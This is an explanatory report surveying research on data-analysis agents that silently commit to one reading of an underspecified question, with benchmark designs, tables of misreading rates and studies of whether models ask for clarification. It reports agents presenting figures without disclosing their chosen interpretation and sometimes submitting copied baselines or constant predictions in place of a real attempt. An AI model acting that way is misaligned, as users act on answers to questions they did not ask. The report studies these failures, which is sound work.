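# How AI data-analysis agents silently misread underspecified questions, and whether a written specification exposes their interpretation

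## What is an underspecified data question, and when is it silently misread?

A data-analysis agent is a language model that answers questions about data by writing and running code or database queries. A user might ask "How many customers did we lose last quarter?" and get back a number, a chart or a paragraph. Questions like this seldom settle everything the calculation needs. This one doesn't say whether a customer with a paused account counts as lost, or whether someone on a free trial counts as a customer. The agent has to decide, and if it doesn't tell the user what it decided, the user may never learn that it answered a different question from the one they had in mind. One proposed remedy is for the agent to write a specification before it runs any analysis. The specification describes the intended analysis in named fields, which a person can read and correct.

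### From question to number

*Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a working agent that receives a question and a schema, the list of tables in the database with their columns and data types. OpenAI's data platform holds about 70,000 datasets, many of them near-duplicates, so much of the work is finding the right table. To find it, the agent also uses past queries, experts' descriptions of the tables and company documents. It then writes a query in SQL, the standard database query language, runs it and checks the result. If the result has zero rows because of a bad filter or a bad join (the step that matches rows of one table with rows of another), the agent revises the query and tries again. Finally, it reports an answer.

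That loop catches results that look wrong, such as an empty table, but misses wrong figures that look plausible. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) states that "nothing in the result of a wrong query marks it as wrong".

To turn a question into a query, a system must make a set of choices. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos, 2025) gives the example "What is the average summer temperature in Copenhagen?" To answer it, a system must choose a procedure (mean or median) and the data to apply it to (which years, and which months count as summer). From here on, an "interpretation" means one complete set of such choices of measure, rows, comparison and goal, enough to turn the question into a definite computation. Often a choice is an operationalization, which turns a concept such as "unusual" or "high-risk" into a computable rule. *Interactive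 Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about how ratings relate to budgets among low-budget horror films. The question does not define "low-budget". The code behind the expected answer sets the threshold at $1,000,000, and other thresholds produce different correlations.

Human analysts face the same choices. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) cites studies in which many researchers analyzed the same dataset with the same question in mind and reached different, sometimes opposing, conclusions. An agent makes these choices faster, and the person asking may never see them.

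### Ambiguous words and underspecified questions

This literature conflates ambiguity with underspecification. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, She, Liang and Kang (2026) use "ambiguity" to mean that an expression has several meanings. A question is underspecified when it and its context together do not determine one course of action, so the same question can be underspecified in one setting and complete in another. For example, "How many active users did we have in May?" is underspecified when the agent has no company document that defines an active user.

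In this report, a question is underspecified if more than one analysis is reasonable given the question, the data and the context supplied. Several of the studies below use the word "ambiguous" instead. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (2024), which draws on linguistics, treats underspecification as a generalization of ambiguity.

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how agents handle loosely framed prediction tasks, provides a notation for underspecification. The agent receives an observation *o* = (*p*, *d*), made up of a prompt *p* and a data package *d*. The set *C*(*o*) contains every interpretation that the observation allows. The task is fully specified if *C*(*o*) has exactly one member and underspecified if it has more than one. The intended interpretation is θ\*, and the one the agent commits to is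 θ̂. An "unflagged misframing" occurs when the agent acts without asking and θ̂ ≠ θ\*.

One of their tasks shows the set growing. In the original version, the agent must predict "count" and the data has a column of that name, so *C*(*o*) has one member as far as the target is concerned. In the altered version, that column is called val_1, there is a decoy column called val_2, and the agent must predict "value", so the set has two members. Context such as a good data dictionary removes members from the set.

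Deciding which interpretations belong in *C*(*o*) takes judgment, though convention rules some out. In *Open Tabular Insight Extraction*, Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos (2026) give the example "What is the average income in Paris?" A system doesn't need to ask whether the user means a town called Paris in the United States, but the question could reasonably refer to the city proper, the metropolitan area or the surrounding Île-de-France region. They argue that the system may choose among these but must disclose its choice, because a reader could otherwise mistake that choice for an objective finding. If the question is "What is the average income?", with no place given, they think the system should ask the user.

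A further test is whether the choice of interpretation changes the answer. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026), a study of questions about Indian mutual funds, defines an open point as material if settling it differently moves the answer by more than the reporting tolerance. For example, an assistant asked for "the returns" of one fund could correctly report 14.72% a year for investors who bought directly or 13.97% for those who went through a distributor, which is a material difference. If the two figures agreed to the last reported digit, the question would still be underspecified, but choosing either interpretation would do no harm.

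Researchers usually need a single answer to score agents against, so they use a ground-truth intent, the interpretation that human annotators agreed to count as correct. This is a convention, and an answer that departs from it may still rest on a reasonable reading. Stoisser and colleagues also describe their θ\* as a convention. They expect an agent to notice that something is missing, but not to guess θ\* from an observation that does not determine it.

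### One question, three answers

The following example is constructed. A retailer asks an agent, "Which region has the worse returns problem?" The database holds these figures:

| | North | South | Worse region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 1,000 | 400 | |
| Orders returned | 80 | 40 | North |
| Share of orders returned | 8% | 10% | South |
| Revenue | $100,000 | $50,000 | |
| Amount refunded | $12,000 | $3,000 | |
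| Refunds as a share of revenue | 12% | 6% | North |

The word "returns" could mean goods sent back or profits on an investment, but the tables make clear which is meant. It is still unclear how to measure the severity of a returns problem, so *C*(*o*) has at least three members: the number of returned orders, their share of all orders, and refunds as a share of revenue. A warehouse manager who has to staff the returns desk cares about the count, a product manager looking for faulty goods or misleading descriptions probably wants the share of orders, and the finance department wants the share of revenue.

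Two of the three interpretations give the same region, so an agent can misread the question and still answer correctly. Suppose the user meant refunds as a share of revenue and the agent counted returned orders. Its answer, "North", would be right by luck. *Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that write SQL, calls a correct result an "ungrounded success" if the agent left at least one open point unresolved, and an incorrect one a "silent failure". A test that checks only the final answer would pass this agent, but the same misreading will produce the wrong region once the figures change enough for the two measures to give different answers.

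### Four ways to go wrong

An execution error is easy to notice. If the agent queries a column called refund_amount when the table has refunded_usd, the database rejects the query. Such errors are fairly common. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) reports undefined tables and columns among the errors of a strong model, Claude Opus 4.6, when it had no chance to correct itself. But the agent can read the error message and try again, and if it never succeeds, the user at least knows there is no answer. Stoisser and colleagues accordingly count runs that time out or yield no valid submission separately from misframings.

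An implementation error is harder to notice. The code runs but does not carry out the interpretation the agent chose. Suppose the agent has decided to compute the share of orders returned, but before counting, it joins the orders to a second table that has one row per item. If each of North's 80 returned orders held two items and every other order held one, the query finds 160 returned rows among 1,080, or 14.8%. North's return rate then appears higher than South's 10%, when it is actually 8%. Xu and colleagues list a related error, the many-to-many join, among the faults that "silently invalidate results".

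In a silent misreading, the agent acts on an interpretation the user did not intend and does not say so in its output. Suppose the head of finance wants to know where refunds reduce revenue most, types the original question, and gets the answer, "South has the worse returns problem, at 10% against 8%." Both figures are correct and the code has no bug, so a colleague who recomputes the figures will confirm them, but the head of finance will now focus on the wrong region.

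This case differs from an ordinary difference of opinion about the question because the agent did not state its interpretation. If it had added that it compared returned orders with all orders, and that refunds as a share of revenue point to North, the user could have corrected the misreading in one line. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, sorts responses to underspecified queries into "Ask", "Assume" and "Unaware", after finding that some agents acknowledged a gap and continued under explicit assumptions. Those labels draw partly on the agent's recorded reasoning, but only the output matters to the user, so an agent that notices the gap while working and leaves it out of the reply has still misread the question silently.

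In the remaining case, the agent ignores something the question stated. Suppose the head of finance instead asks, "Which region loses the larger share of its revenue to refunds?" The question now specifies the measure, but the agent still reports South, based on returned orders. No reasonable reading of the question supports that answer. Yadav and colleagues call one form of this error a "mislabel". GPT-4.1 was asked for the net inflow into a category of funds, but the only figure in the record it was given was the month's change in assets. It presented that figure, which was 2.9 times the true net inflow, as the net inflow.

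The last two cases look alike because both give a clean figure that answers the wrong question. Anyone who knows the question and what was computed can spot a failure to follow the question, but catching a silent misreading also requires knowing what the user wanted. Yadav and colleagues saw this gap when they had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judge answers using the data and a data dictionary, but without the user's intended reading. It identified 40 of 44 mislabels but accepted 42 of 52 answers that had silently chosen one reading of a vague question.

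Much of the evidence does not distinguish these cases. *TAHOE* (2026), on turning plain-language questions into SQL, divides failures into queries that the database rejects and "semantic errors" that run but return the wrong data. The second category covers every case except the execution error. Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, compare what agents build with a ground-truth intent. The errors they count include dropped objectives and constraints that were stated in the question, so their totals are not a count of silent misreadings. Benchmark scores can also overstate semantic errors. When Liu and colleagues had an AI model audit the SQL answers that a strict automatic test had rejected, it found a semantic error in only 35.0% of them. It attributed the rest to underspecified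 questions, artificial test data, quirks of the comparison program and suspected faults in the benchmark's own reference queries.

Mislabels and silent readings can be hard to tell apart. In the study by Yadav and colleagues, AI coders largely agreed on which answers were wrong, but not on which of the two categories each wrong answer belonged to. A person with finance training who recoded a sample matched the original coding of this distinction in 33 of 34 cases, so it is workable, at least where the possible readings have formal definitions.

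### What "inspectable" asks for

An interpretation is inspectable if a person can check it against the question without reading the code, as with "Refunds as a share of revenue, all orders, North against South". A long query isn't inspectable in this sense. Xu and colleagues show one of more than 180 lines and remark that it is hard to know whether it joins the right tables. In direct generation, the agent goes from the question to code in one pass without writing a specification, so the code may be the only full record of how it interpreted the question. Gathani and colleagues found that people then discovered a misrepresented objective only by going through the code line by line. In their alternative, the model writes a specification, and a compiler, which is a fixed program, turns it into a running analysis the same way every time.

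To check a specification, a reader compares the question with the agent's written account of the analysis. This doesn't require studying the numerical signals inside the model, as researchers do to explain how a network arrived at its output. An outside test can also show which task a model took a message to describe. In *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, a study of messages between language models, Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026) show the receiving model a message and have it choose among descriptions of the intended task, several similar tasks and "none of these". In a separate run, they let it carry out the task. Comparing the two results distinguishes a model that misunderstood the message from one that understood it but could not do the task, without relying on the model's internals or its own account of its reasoning.

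A stated interpretation is faithful if it matches what the agent computes. An inspectable statement can still be unfaithful, as when a specification describes the metric as refunds as a share of revenue but the code below it counts returned orders. Being inspectable also doesn't by itself make results more accurate or guarantee that anyone will notice a mistake in the statement. For example, the head of finance could read "returned orders as a share of all orders", think it sounds about right, and approve it.

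## How often do agents answer a different question, and which parts do they misread?

How often agents silently misread questions depends on how many questions are underspecified and how agents respond to them. Estimates of how common such questions are vary widely. *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* (Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues, 2023) cites one study that classed up to 87% of the queries on a Stack Exchange database as underspecified, and another that found ambiguous column names in 11% of queries. The two studies counted different things, and their figures may not apply elsewhere, such as to questions from a finance department. Experiments on how agents respond are more informative, because the experimenter can remove one piece of information from a clear task and observe what the agent does.

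### One missing piece of information

Stoisser and colleagues built their benchmark, Ambig-DS, by taking prediction tasks from two existing benchmarks and making an underspecified twin of each. They removed the information about which column to predict from 51 DSBench tasks, and the scoring metric (the rule that turns predictions into a grade) from 61 MLE-bench tasks. The original scoring program grades both versions, so a drop in score comes from the missing information and not from a different test. In the main experiment, the agents had nobody to ask, but they could state an assumption or decline to submit. Human reviewers and language models checked that each altered task still allowed at least two plausible readings once the agent had seen the data, and that the choice between them affected the work.

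The tasks with a missing target needed a second column that an agent could reasonably take for the real one, like val_2 in the earlier example, which comes from a task about bike rentals. Stoisser and colleagues made each decoy by dealing out the target's own values to different rows:

1. They picked visible columns with only a weak relation to the true target and combined them into one score per row.
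2. They sorted the rows by that score and gave the lowest row the smallest target value, the next row the second smallest, and so on.
3. They added noise, aiming for a decoy that a standard prediction algorithm could predict about as well as the target.

The decoy therefore has the same distribution of values as the target but follows a different pattern. In 7 of the 51 tasks, the algorithm's scores on the two columns still differed by more than 0.1, so the match in predictability wasn't perfect. But Stoisser and colleagues also tried six ways of telling which column was real, including asking frontier models. The six methods picked the true target in 49% to 63% of tasks, which is statistically no better than guessing.

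They then ran five models, from small and cheap to the strongest they had:

| Model | Chose the wrong target | Reply mentioned no choice of target | Score, clear version | Score, underspecified version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 25% | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47% | 50% | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 88% | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 44% | 0.64 | 0.49 |
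| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 30% | 0.61 | 0.32 |

A score of 0 means no improvement on a baseline solution, and 1 means the run matched the best known result. Runs averaged between 0.70 and 0.85 when the agent aimed at the right column, and between 0.13 and 0.17 when it aimed at a wrong one.

The wrong-target rates of 39% to 63% are largely a result of the design. If nothing distinguishes two columns, even a capable agent can only pick at random and will be wrong about half the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were wrong more often than that. An agent can exceed 50% by sometimes predicting neither column. In the bike-rental task, Gemini 3 Flash decided that val_1 and val_2 were the counts of casual and registered riders and predicted their sum.

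Stoisser and colleagues write in their introduction that the agents did not flag the ambiguity in any of these tasks, but their audit of the transcripts and replies found that GPT-5.4 flagged its choice in 4% of its runs. The other models never did. The audit counted a choice as flagged only if the reply named it and invited the user to change it. Many more replies named the chosen target without inviting a correction. A user who reads "I predicted val_1" in such a reply at least has a chance to object.

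The output of those runs reveals the interpretation, so they are not silent misreadings. The audit does not report how often the runs that chose wrongly named their choice. If they did so as often as the rest, the share of tasks that ended in a silent misreading would be roughly 11% for Gemini 3 Flash, 17% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19% for GPT-5.4, 24% for GPT-5.4 Nano and 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rough estimates suggest that models differ more in how often they disclose their choice than in how often they guess wrong.

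In one of the tasks with a missing metric, the agent must detect cactuses in aerial photographs. The original prompt specifies ROC-AUC, a metric that rewards probabilities that rank photographs with a cactus above those without. In the altered prompt, Stoisser and colleagues mention only "a standard evaluation procedure for this task". An agent that submits plain yes-or-no labels may lose points without knowing it.

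| Model | Pursued a different objective | Made no real attempt at a model | Silent failures in total | Score, clear version | Score, underspecified version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5% | 11% | 16% | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 13% | 49% | 62% | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 21% | 39% | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 33% | 46% | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 8% | 19% | 0.26 | 0.22 |

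The totals of 16% to 62% overstate misreading. In most of these failures, the agent submitted a copied baseline or a constant prediction, which is closer to giving up than to answering a different question. For four of the five models, such submissions were about as common when the agent could ask for the metric. Only the 5% to 18% of runs that pursued a different objective are misreadings. These were mostly silent, since only GPT-5.4 named the metric it had assumed, and it did so in 18% of its replies.

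Most company databases have descriptive column names such as gross_revenue and net_revenue, rather than val_1 and val_2, and often there is a data dictionary or a set of past queries that favors one column. An agent working with such data should guess right more often than these agents did. But it may also be less likely to notice that it is guessing, because net_revenue looks like a complete answer to a question about revenue, whereas names like val_1 and val_2 make it clear that something is missing.

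The audit is consistent with this suspicion. Gemini 3 Flash explicitly noted the missing target in 64% of its transcripts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 42%, but none of the five models explicitly noted the missing metric, which leaves no odd-looking column in the data. Stoisser and colleagues warn against directly comparing the two sets of tasks, which come from different benchmarks. They present their results as evidence that this failure exists, not as an estimate of how common it is in practice.

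### Concepts without a formula

The underspecified part of an ordinary question is often a concept rather than a column. In *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems*, Mahmud and Kandogan (2026) wrote 250 questions about finance, human resources and road safety, using phrases such as "unusually large withdrawals". An agent based on GPT-4o received the schema, column descriptions, summary statistics and sample values, and wrote an SQL query for each question. The data could answer 236 of the questions. For 153 of these (65%), the query ran without error, but Mahmud and Kandogan judged that it computed a different concept from the one in the question.

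They sorted the 153 failures into five classes:

| Class | Share of failures | Question | What the agent's query did | What they would have preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative grounding | 28% | Unusually large withdrawals | `WHERE amount > 10000` | `WHERE amount > AVG(amount) + 2*STDDEV(amount)` |
| Process reasoning | 26% | Recurring overdrafts | `WHERE balance < 0` | A check for repeated overdrafts in the account's history |
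| Policy grounding | 19% | Reportable transactions | `WHERE amount > 50000` | The threshold in the reporting policy |
| Role confusion | 14% | Most demanding jobs | `ORDER BY COUNT(*)` | A ranking by required qualifications |
| Quantitative reasoning | 13% | Highest fatality rate | `ORDER BY SUM(fatalities)` | `SUM(fatalities) / COUNT(*)` |

In comparative grounding, a word like "unusual" has meaning only relative to the rest of the data, but the agent used a round number instead. In process reasoning, the question is about a pattern over time, but the query checks each row separately, so a single overdraft puts an account on the list. Policy grounding concerns terms that an institution has defined, such as which transactions a bank must report. Role confusion means using a column as evidence for something it doesn't measure. For example, `COUNT(*)` gives the number of rows for each job title,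 which shows how common a job is, not how demanding it is. In quantitative reasoning, the agent used the wrong formula for a figure. When asked for the total amount paid back on a loan, it multiplied the monthly payment by the duration and then added the principal, which counted the principal twice.

These classes differ in how much the question's wording contributed to the error. A request for the highest fatality rate rules out a ranking by total deaths, and no reading of "total amount paid back" includes the principal twice, so the agent got those questions wrong even though they were clear. "Recurring" is partly open to interpretation because the question doesn't specify how many overdrafts count or over what period, but one is too few on any reading. For reportable transactions, the agent lacked the policy document, so any threshold it chose was a guess, and it should have said so.

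Only the comparative questions are fully open, and for those the preferred query is just one reasonable choice. Withdrawals tend to include a few very large sums, which inflate both the average and the standard deviation, so a bank might do better to flag the top 1% or compare each withdrawal with the customer's own history. The filter `amount > 10000` is flawed because the number is arbitrary and the user may never see it.

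The 65% mixes open choices with failures to do what the question asked, as do the errors that Gathani and colleagues counted in their what-if interfaces, so it is not a rate of silent misreading. It also comes from a single agent, built on a 2024 model, and depends on the judgment of the two researchers who wrote the questions. They report no measure of how well independent judges would agree with them.

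Mahmud and Kandogan checked whether their own questions caused the high failure rate by running the agent on questions from BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark that other researchers wrote. They found the same kind of failure in 19 of 31 finance questions (61%) and in 88 of 130 questions that BIRD's creators had labeled challenging (68%). The high rate is therefore not specific to their questions, but it could still be specific to their agent or their standards. They call for tests with other models and other kinds of documentation.

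### Ambiguous wording and overlapping columns

In other cases the concepts are plain but the sentence can be read in two ways. Saparina and Lapata (2024), in *AMBROSIA*, collected 1,277 such questions, each with a database that leaves every reading open. The questions fall into three types:

- **Scope.** "What activities does each gym offer?" could ask for a separate list for every gym or for the activities that all gyms have in common.
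- **Attachment.** In a request for "screenwriters and editors on a work-for-hire contract", the contract may apply to both groups or only to the editors.
- **Vagueness.** "Who issued CD Special?", a question about a savings product, could ask for the bank, the branch or both.

Bhaskar and colleagues had earlier built a benchmark, AmbiQT, in which the ambiguity comes from the schema. They altered existing databases so that two columns or two tables fit the same word, the same information was available with or without a join, or a total could be either computed from raw rows or read from a stored figure. A natural example of such overlap is "What is the capacity of O2 Arena?" when the table has separate columns for seated and standing capacity.

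The original scores are out of date, but they show how systems first performed. In 2023, Bhaskar and colleagues found that systems' top five queries seldom included both valid ones, because most of the five were small variations on the same query. In 2024, the best model on AMBROSIA, Llama 3-70B, wrote a correct query for only 31% of the valid readings of ambiguous questions, even though it was instructed to cover them all. It also strongly favoured one kind of reading. Where it got at least one reading right, it treated each item separately in more than 80% of questions like the gym example, and applied the condition to both groups in more than 97% of questions like the contract example. Users who share the model's usual reading will rarely notice a problem, but anyone who means the other one will usually get the wrong rows.

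Yin, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems on both benchmarks in *Probing Ambiguity*. For 440 AMBROSIA questions, they counted how often a system with access to the full database covered every valid reading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, simply told to write several interpretations, did this for 59% of the questions. Their own method, AIR, in which one agent proposes a reading and another must find a different one, reached 76%. IntentRL, a model that Saparina and Lapata had trained on AMBROSIA's own training questions, reached 82%.

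These figures make the systems look better than they are, because 309 of the 440 questions had only one reading. For the ambiguous questions, Yin and colleagues cite earlier results in which IntentRL found 82% of the valid readings and a much larger model without that training found 46%. Training has thus achieved more than prompting, but it has carried over only partly to ambiguity that comes from the schema. On AmbiQT, IntentRL found both readings for about half the questions, and AIR found both for 44%.

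Some of the remaining misses look like everyday misreadings. When asked what experience a job requires, AIR reported the column for minimum years and left out the one for preferred years. An applicant who reads the answer would not learn that the employer prefers more experience.

These tests prompt the system to look for several readings of a question, which few users would think to do. They measure whether a model can find alternative readings when asked. In ordinary use, the same model may still return one answer without mentioning the others.

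### What stronger agents still get wrong

*What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (Patel, Jha and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence on whether misreading fades along with models' other errors as newer models replace older ones. The researchers, from Berkeley and Stanford, ran three OpenAI models as coding agents: o3 from early 2025, GPT-5 from mid-2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol from mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, TAG-Bench and the Data Agent Benchmark. TAG-Bench requires exact computation together with judgment and general knowledge. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) introduced the Data Agent Benchmark in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* to reflect company data scattered across several database systems.

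GPT-5.6 Sol scored more than 35 percentage points higher than o3 on the Data Agent Benchmark, and it did about as well as expert-written queries on TAG-Bench. Execution errors became less common with each generation of models. More than 60% of GPT-5.6 Sol's remaining failures fell into three groups: misunderstanding the task or using an invalid proxy for what was asked; using the wrong table, column or metric; and confusing entities or the identifiers that link tables.

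This is a share of failures, not of all questions, so it can rise even when a model misreads fewer questions than its predecessor, if its other errors have fallen faster. The groups also include errors other than misreading. For example, an agent that joins tables on the wrong identifier has usually made a technical mistake rather than chosen an interpretation. GPT-5.6 Sol itself assigned each failure to a group, and a model that misunderstood a question may also misjudge why the answer was wrong.

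Patel and colleagues attribute these failures to missing knowledge of the particular data, and one of their experiments supports this. When they gave the agent notes that the same model had written after studying 12 sample tasks, its accuracy on the remaining tasks rose by 19 points. The notes include advice on identifying the population and measure a question refers to.

*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) also traces most wrong values to agents using the wrong slice of the data or drawing wrong conclusions from documents and the web, not to arithmetic. In *AvalancheBench* (2026), a test of agents on company data, agents lost the most points on interpreting the requirements. They also sometimes used a fixed text pattern where the task called for judging what a passage meant. The agents could meet such requirements but did not always do so, which suggests lapses rather than a lack of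 ability. Not every such lapse starts from an underspecified question.

*Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the question's wording, because it compares failures on two corrected versions of the same text-to-SQL test. In one version, the correctors repaired both the flawed questions and the faulty reference queries. In the other, they repaired only the queries. The paper attributes ten failures on each version to defects in the model. It attributes another 24 to ambiguity on the version with the original questions, and fewer on the version with repaired questions. The model's skill at writing SQL was the same in both cases, and clearer questions removed some of its failures.

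Models newer than GPT-5.6 Sol may do better, but there is reason for doubt. GPT-6.1 Sol, the judge in the mutual-fund study by Yadav and colleagues, accepted most of the answers that were based on an unstated interpretation of a vague question. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, a survey of the field by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists missing clarification among four open problems that let wrong answers go unnoticed.

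### When there is no single right interpretation

Calculating any of these error rates requires assuming that each question has a right interpretation, and research on human analysts casts doubt on that assumption for some questions. In one study, 29 teams received the same data on soccer referees and were asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*.

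*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes two larger cases. In one, 73 teams tested the same hypothesis about social policy and disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative. In the other, 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses on shared data, and the spread between teams was comparable to the statistical uncertainty within any single analysis. Bertran and colleagues attribute such differences to an accumulation of reasonable decisions rather than to mistakes or a lack of expertise.

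Bertran and colleagues then repeated the exercise with AI analysts, using four models and three datasets: the soccer data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers and a long-running survey of American voters. They fixed the quantity each analyst had to estimate, such as the difference in the probability of a red card. This rules out misreadings in which one analyst reports a count and another a rate. A separate AI auditor then removed about a third of the 4,946 runs for faults such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity.

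The 3,303 runs that passed still disagreed. On whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that match their ideology more closely, some valid runs found a positive effect and others a negative one. The differences came from choices such as how many variables to control for, which type of regression to use and how to combine survey years. A specification that recorded only the measure would have looked the same for all of these runs. Adding fields helps only if they cover the choices that affect the result. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 choices that researchers recovered from AI analysts' work fell outside the researchers' fixed list of categories, and at least one unlisted choice changed the conclusion.

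The instructions also affected the results. Bertran and colleagues told some analysts that the hypothesis was implausible and pushed others to search hard for supporting results. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between the two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* reports a stronger effect of belief. Agents with opposing prior beliefs explored different sets of analyses and often reached opposing conclusions in politics, public health, psychology and biology. The two studies used different personas and questions, so they don't settle how much belief alone matters. But both suggest that a user who asks an agent to "show that the campaign worked" may get a different analysis from one who asks whether it did.

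*When AI Analysts Disagree* argues that many empirical questions have no uniquely best analysis. If so, training AI analysts to give the response that people prefer can't make them converge on the best analysis of those questions. A more capable model could hide the disagreement by making the same choice every time, but it would not remove it.

An agent can misread a question only if the person asking had a particular interpretation in mind. The head of finance who asks about returns wants a specific figure, so an agent can give the wrong one even though the question doesn't specify which. Someone who asks whether referees are biased probably has no particular regression in mind, so the agent can't miss the intended interpretation, but it is at fault if it presents one defensible result as the only one.

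Benchmarks that accept a fixed set of answers make this difference harder to see. Yin and colleagues describe an AMBROSIA question that asks for lobbies or terraces that "can accommodate 500 people". The reference query returns only venues with a capacity of exactly 500. AIR also returned larger venues, so the benchmark marked its answer wrong, even though most people booking a venue would want those included.

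## Why do language models commit to one interpretation without saying so?

In a silent misreading, the agent settles on one interpretation and doesn't mention that choice in its reply. Some explanations cover only the first step. For example, if a database doesn't define "active user", the agent has to guess, but it could still tell the user what it guessed. Researchers have tested some of the proposed causes, mostly on general-knowledge questions rather than data analysis, and the others remain conjecture.

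### Noticing an ambiguity and answering anyway

Perhaps models simply don't notice when a question is open. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested this with 1,000 general-knowledge questions from a dataset called AmbigQA, whose annotators had marked 575 of them as ambiguous and 425 as clear. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because a different actress played the part in each film version. The study used ten models in three settings:

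1. **Question answering.** The model received the question with an instruction to answer it directly.
2. **Ambiguity judgment.** The model had to say whether the question was ambiguous.
3. **Behavioral analysis.** Another model, GPT-5 nano, read the replies from the first setting and recorded whether each one answered, refused or asked a clarifying question.

Su and Cardie ran the models both with and without Wikipedia passages retrieved for the question.

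| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked for clarification on ambiguous questions | The same, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65% | 61% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 49% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61% | 41% | 0.7% | 0% |
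| Claude Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 63% | 0.3% | 0% |

The first two columns come from runs without passages. When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, eight of the ten models recognized between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when asked to answer the questions, seven models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous ones, and the other three answered between 86% and 93%. No model asked for clarification more than 5% of the time.

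Su and Cardie call this pattern "knowing but not showing", but the second column suggests that many of the models were poor at recognizing ambiguity. Qwen2.5-14B labeled 70% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68% of the clear ones, so it could hardly tell them apart. Claude Sonnet separated them best, with a difference of only 24 percentage points. Asking a model whether a question is ambiguous may itself push it toward finding ambiguity.

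The study also measures whether models ask for clarification, not whether they state their interpretation. A reply such as "Quvenzhané Wallis played Annie in the 2014 film" counts as a direct answer, although it tells the reader which film the answer refers to. The instruction to answer directly also discouraged questions. In an appendix, Su and Cardie report accuracy with an option named "refuse if ambiguous". GPT-4o's accuracy on ambiguous questions was almost the same with the option (53.6%) as without it (53.4%), so the model probably rarely refused.

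Retrieved passages made eight of the ten models ask clarifying questions even less often. They also changed some models' judgments. GPT-4o recognized 80% of the ambiguous questions without passages but only 62% with them. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat relevant passages as a sign that the question has an answer.

A data-analysis agent always sees a schema, and a column called revenue could have the same effect on a question about revenue. This is an inference, since the study included no databases. A schema that lists both gross_revenue and net_revenue might instead draw attention to the choice. The models studied are also old. The newest OpenAI model is GPT-4.1, and the two Claude models are version 3.5 in the text but 4.5 in one appendix table.

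When models explained why a question was ambiguous, they mentioned missing scope less often than people did, and mentioned names shared by several people or things more often. Scope is the level or subset a question covers, such as a whole war or a single battle. In a data question, the equivalent is which rows to include, and an agent that doesn't notice the scope is missing will tend to include every row in the table.

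### Newer agents still rarely ask

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* tests more recent systems, though on research questions that call for a long written report. The researchers made questions from three benchmarks less specific and gave them to three agents: GPT-5.4 with search tools, and two smaller models trained for this kind of research, DR Tulu-8B and Tongyi-DR. They made three kinds of change: removing the scope (such as a time, place or population), replacing technical terms with vague ones, and deleting the user's stated preferences. Some versions of a question had only one of these changes, and others had every change that applied.

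They then sorted the responses into "Ask", "Assume" (the agent recognized the gap but continued under an explicit assumption) and "Unaware" (it showed no sign of recognizing the gap). The ranges in this table run across the three benchmarks:

| Agent | Details removed | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | Scope only | 0% | 7–42% | 58–93% |
| DR Tulu-8B | All | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
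| GPT-5.4 with tools | Scope only | 0–2% | 5–43% | 57–93% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | All | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi-DR | Scope only | 0% | 3–15% | 85–97% |
| Tongyi-DR | All | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

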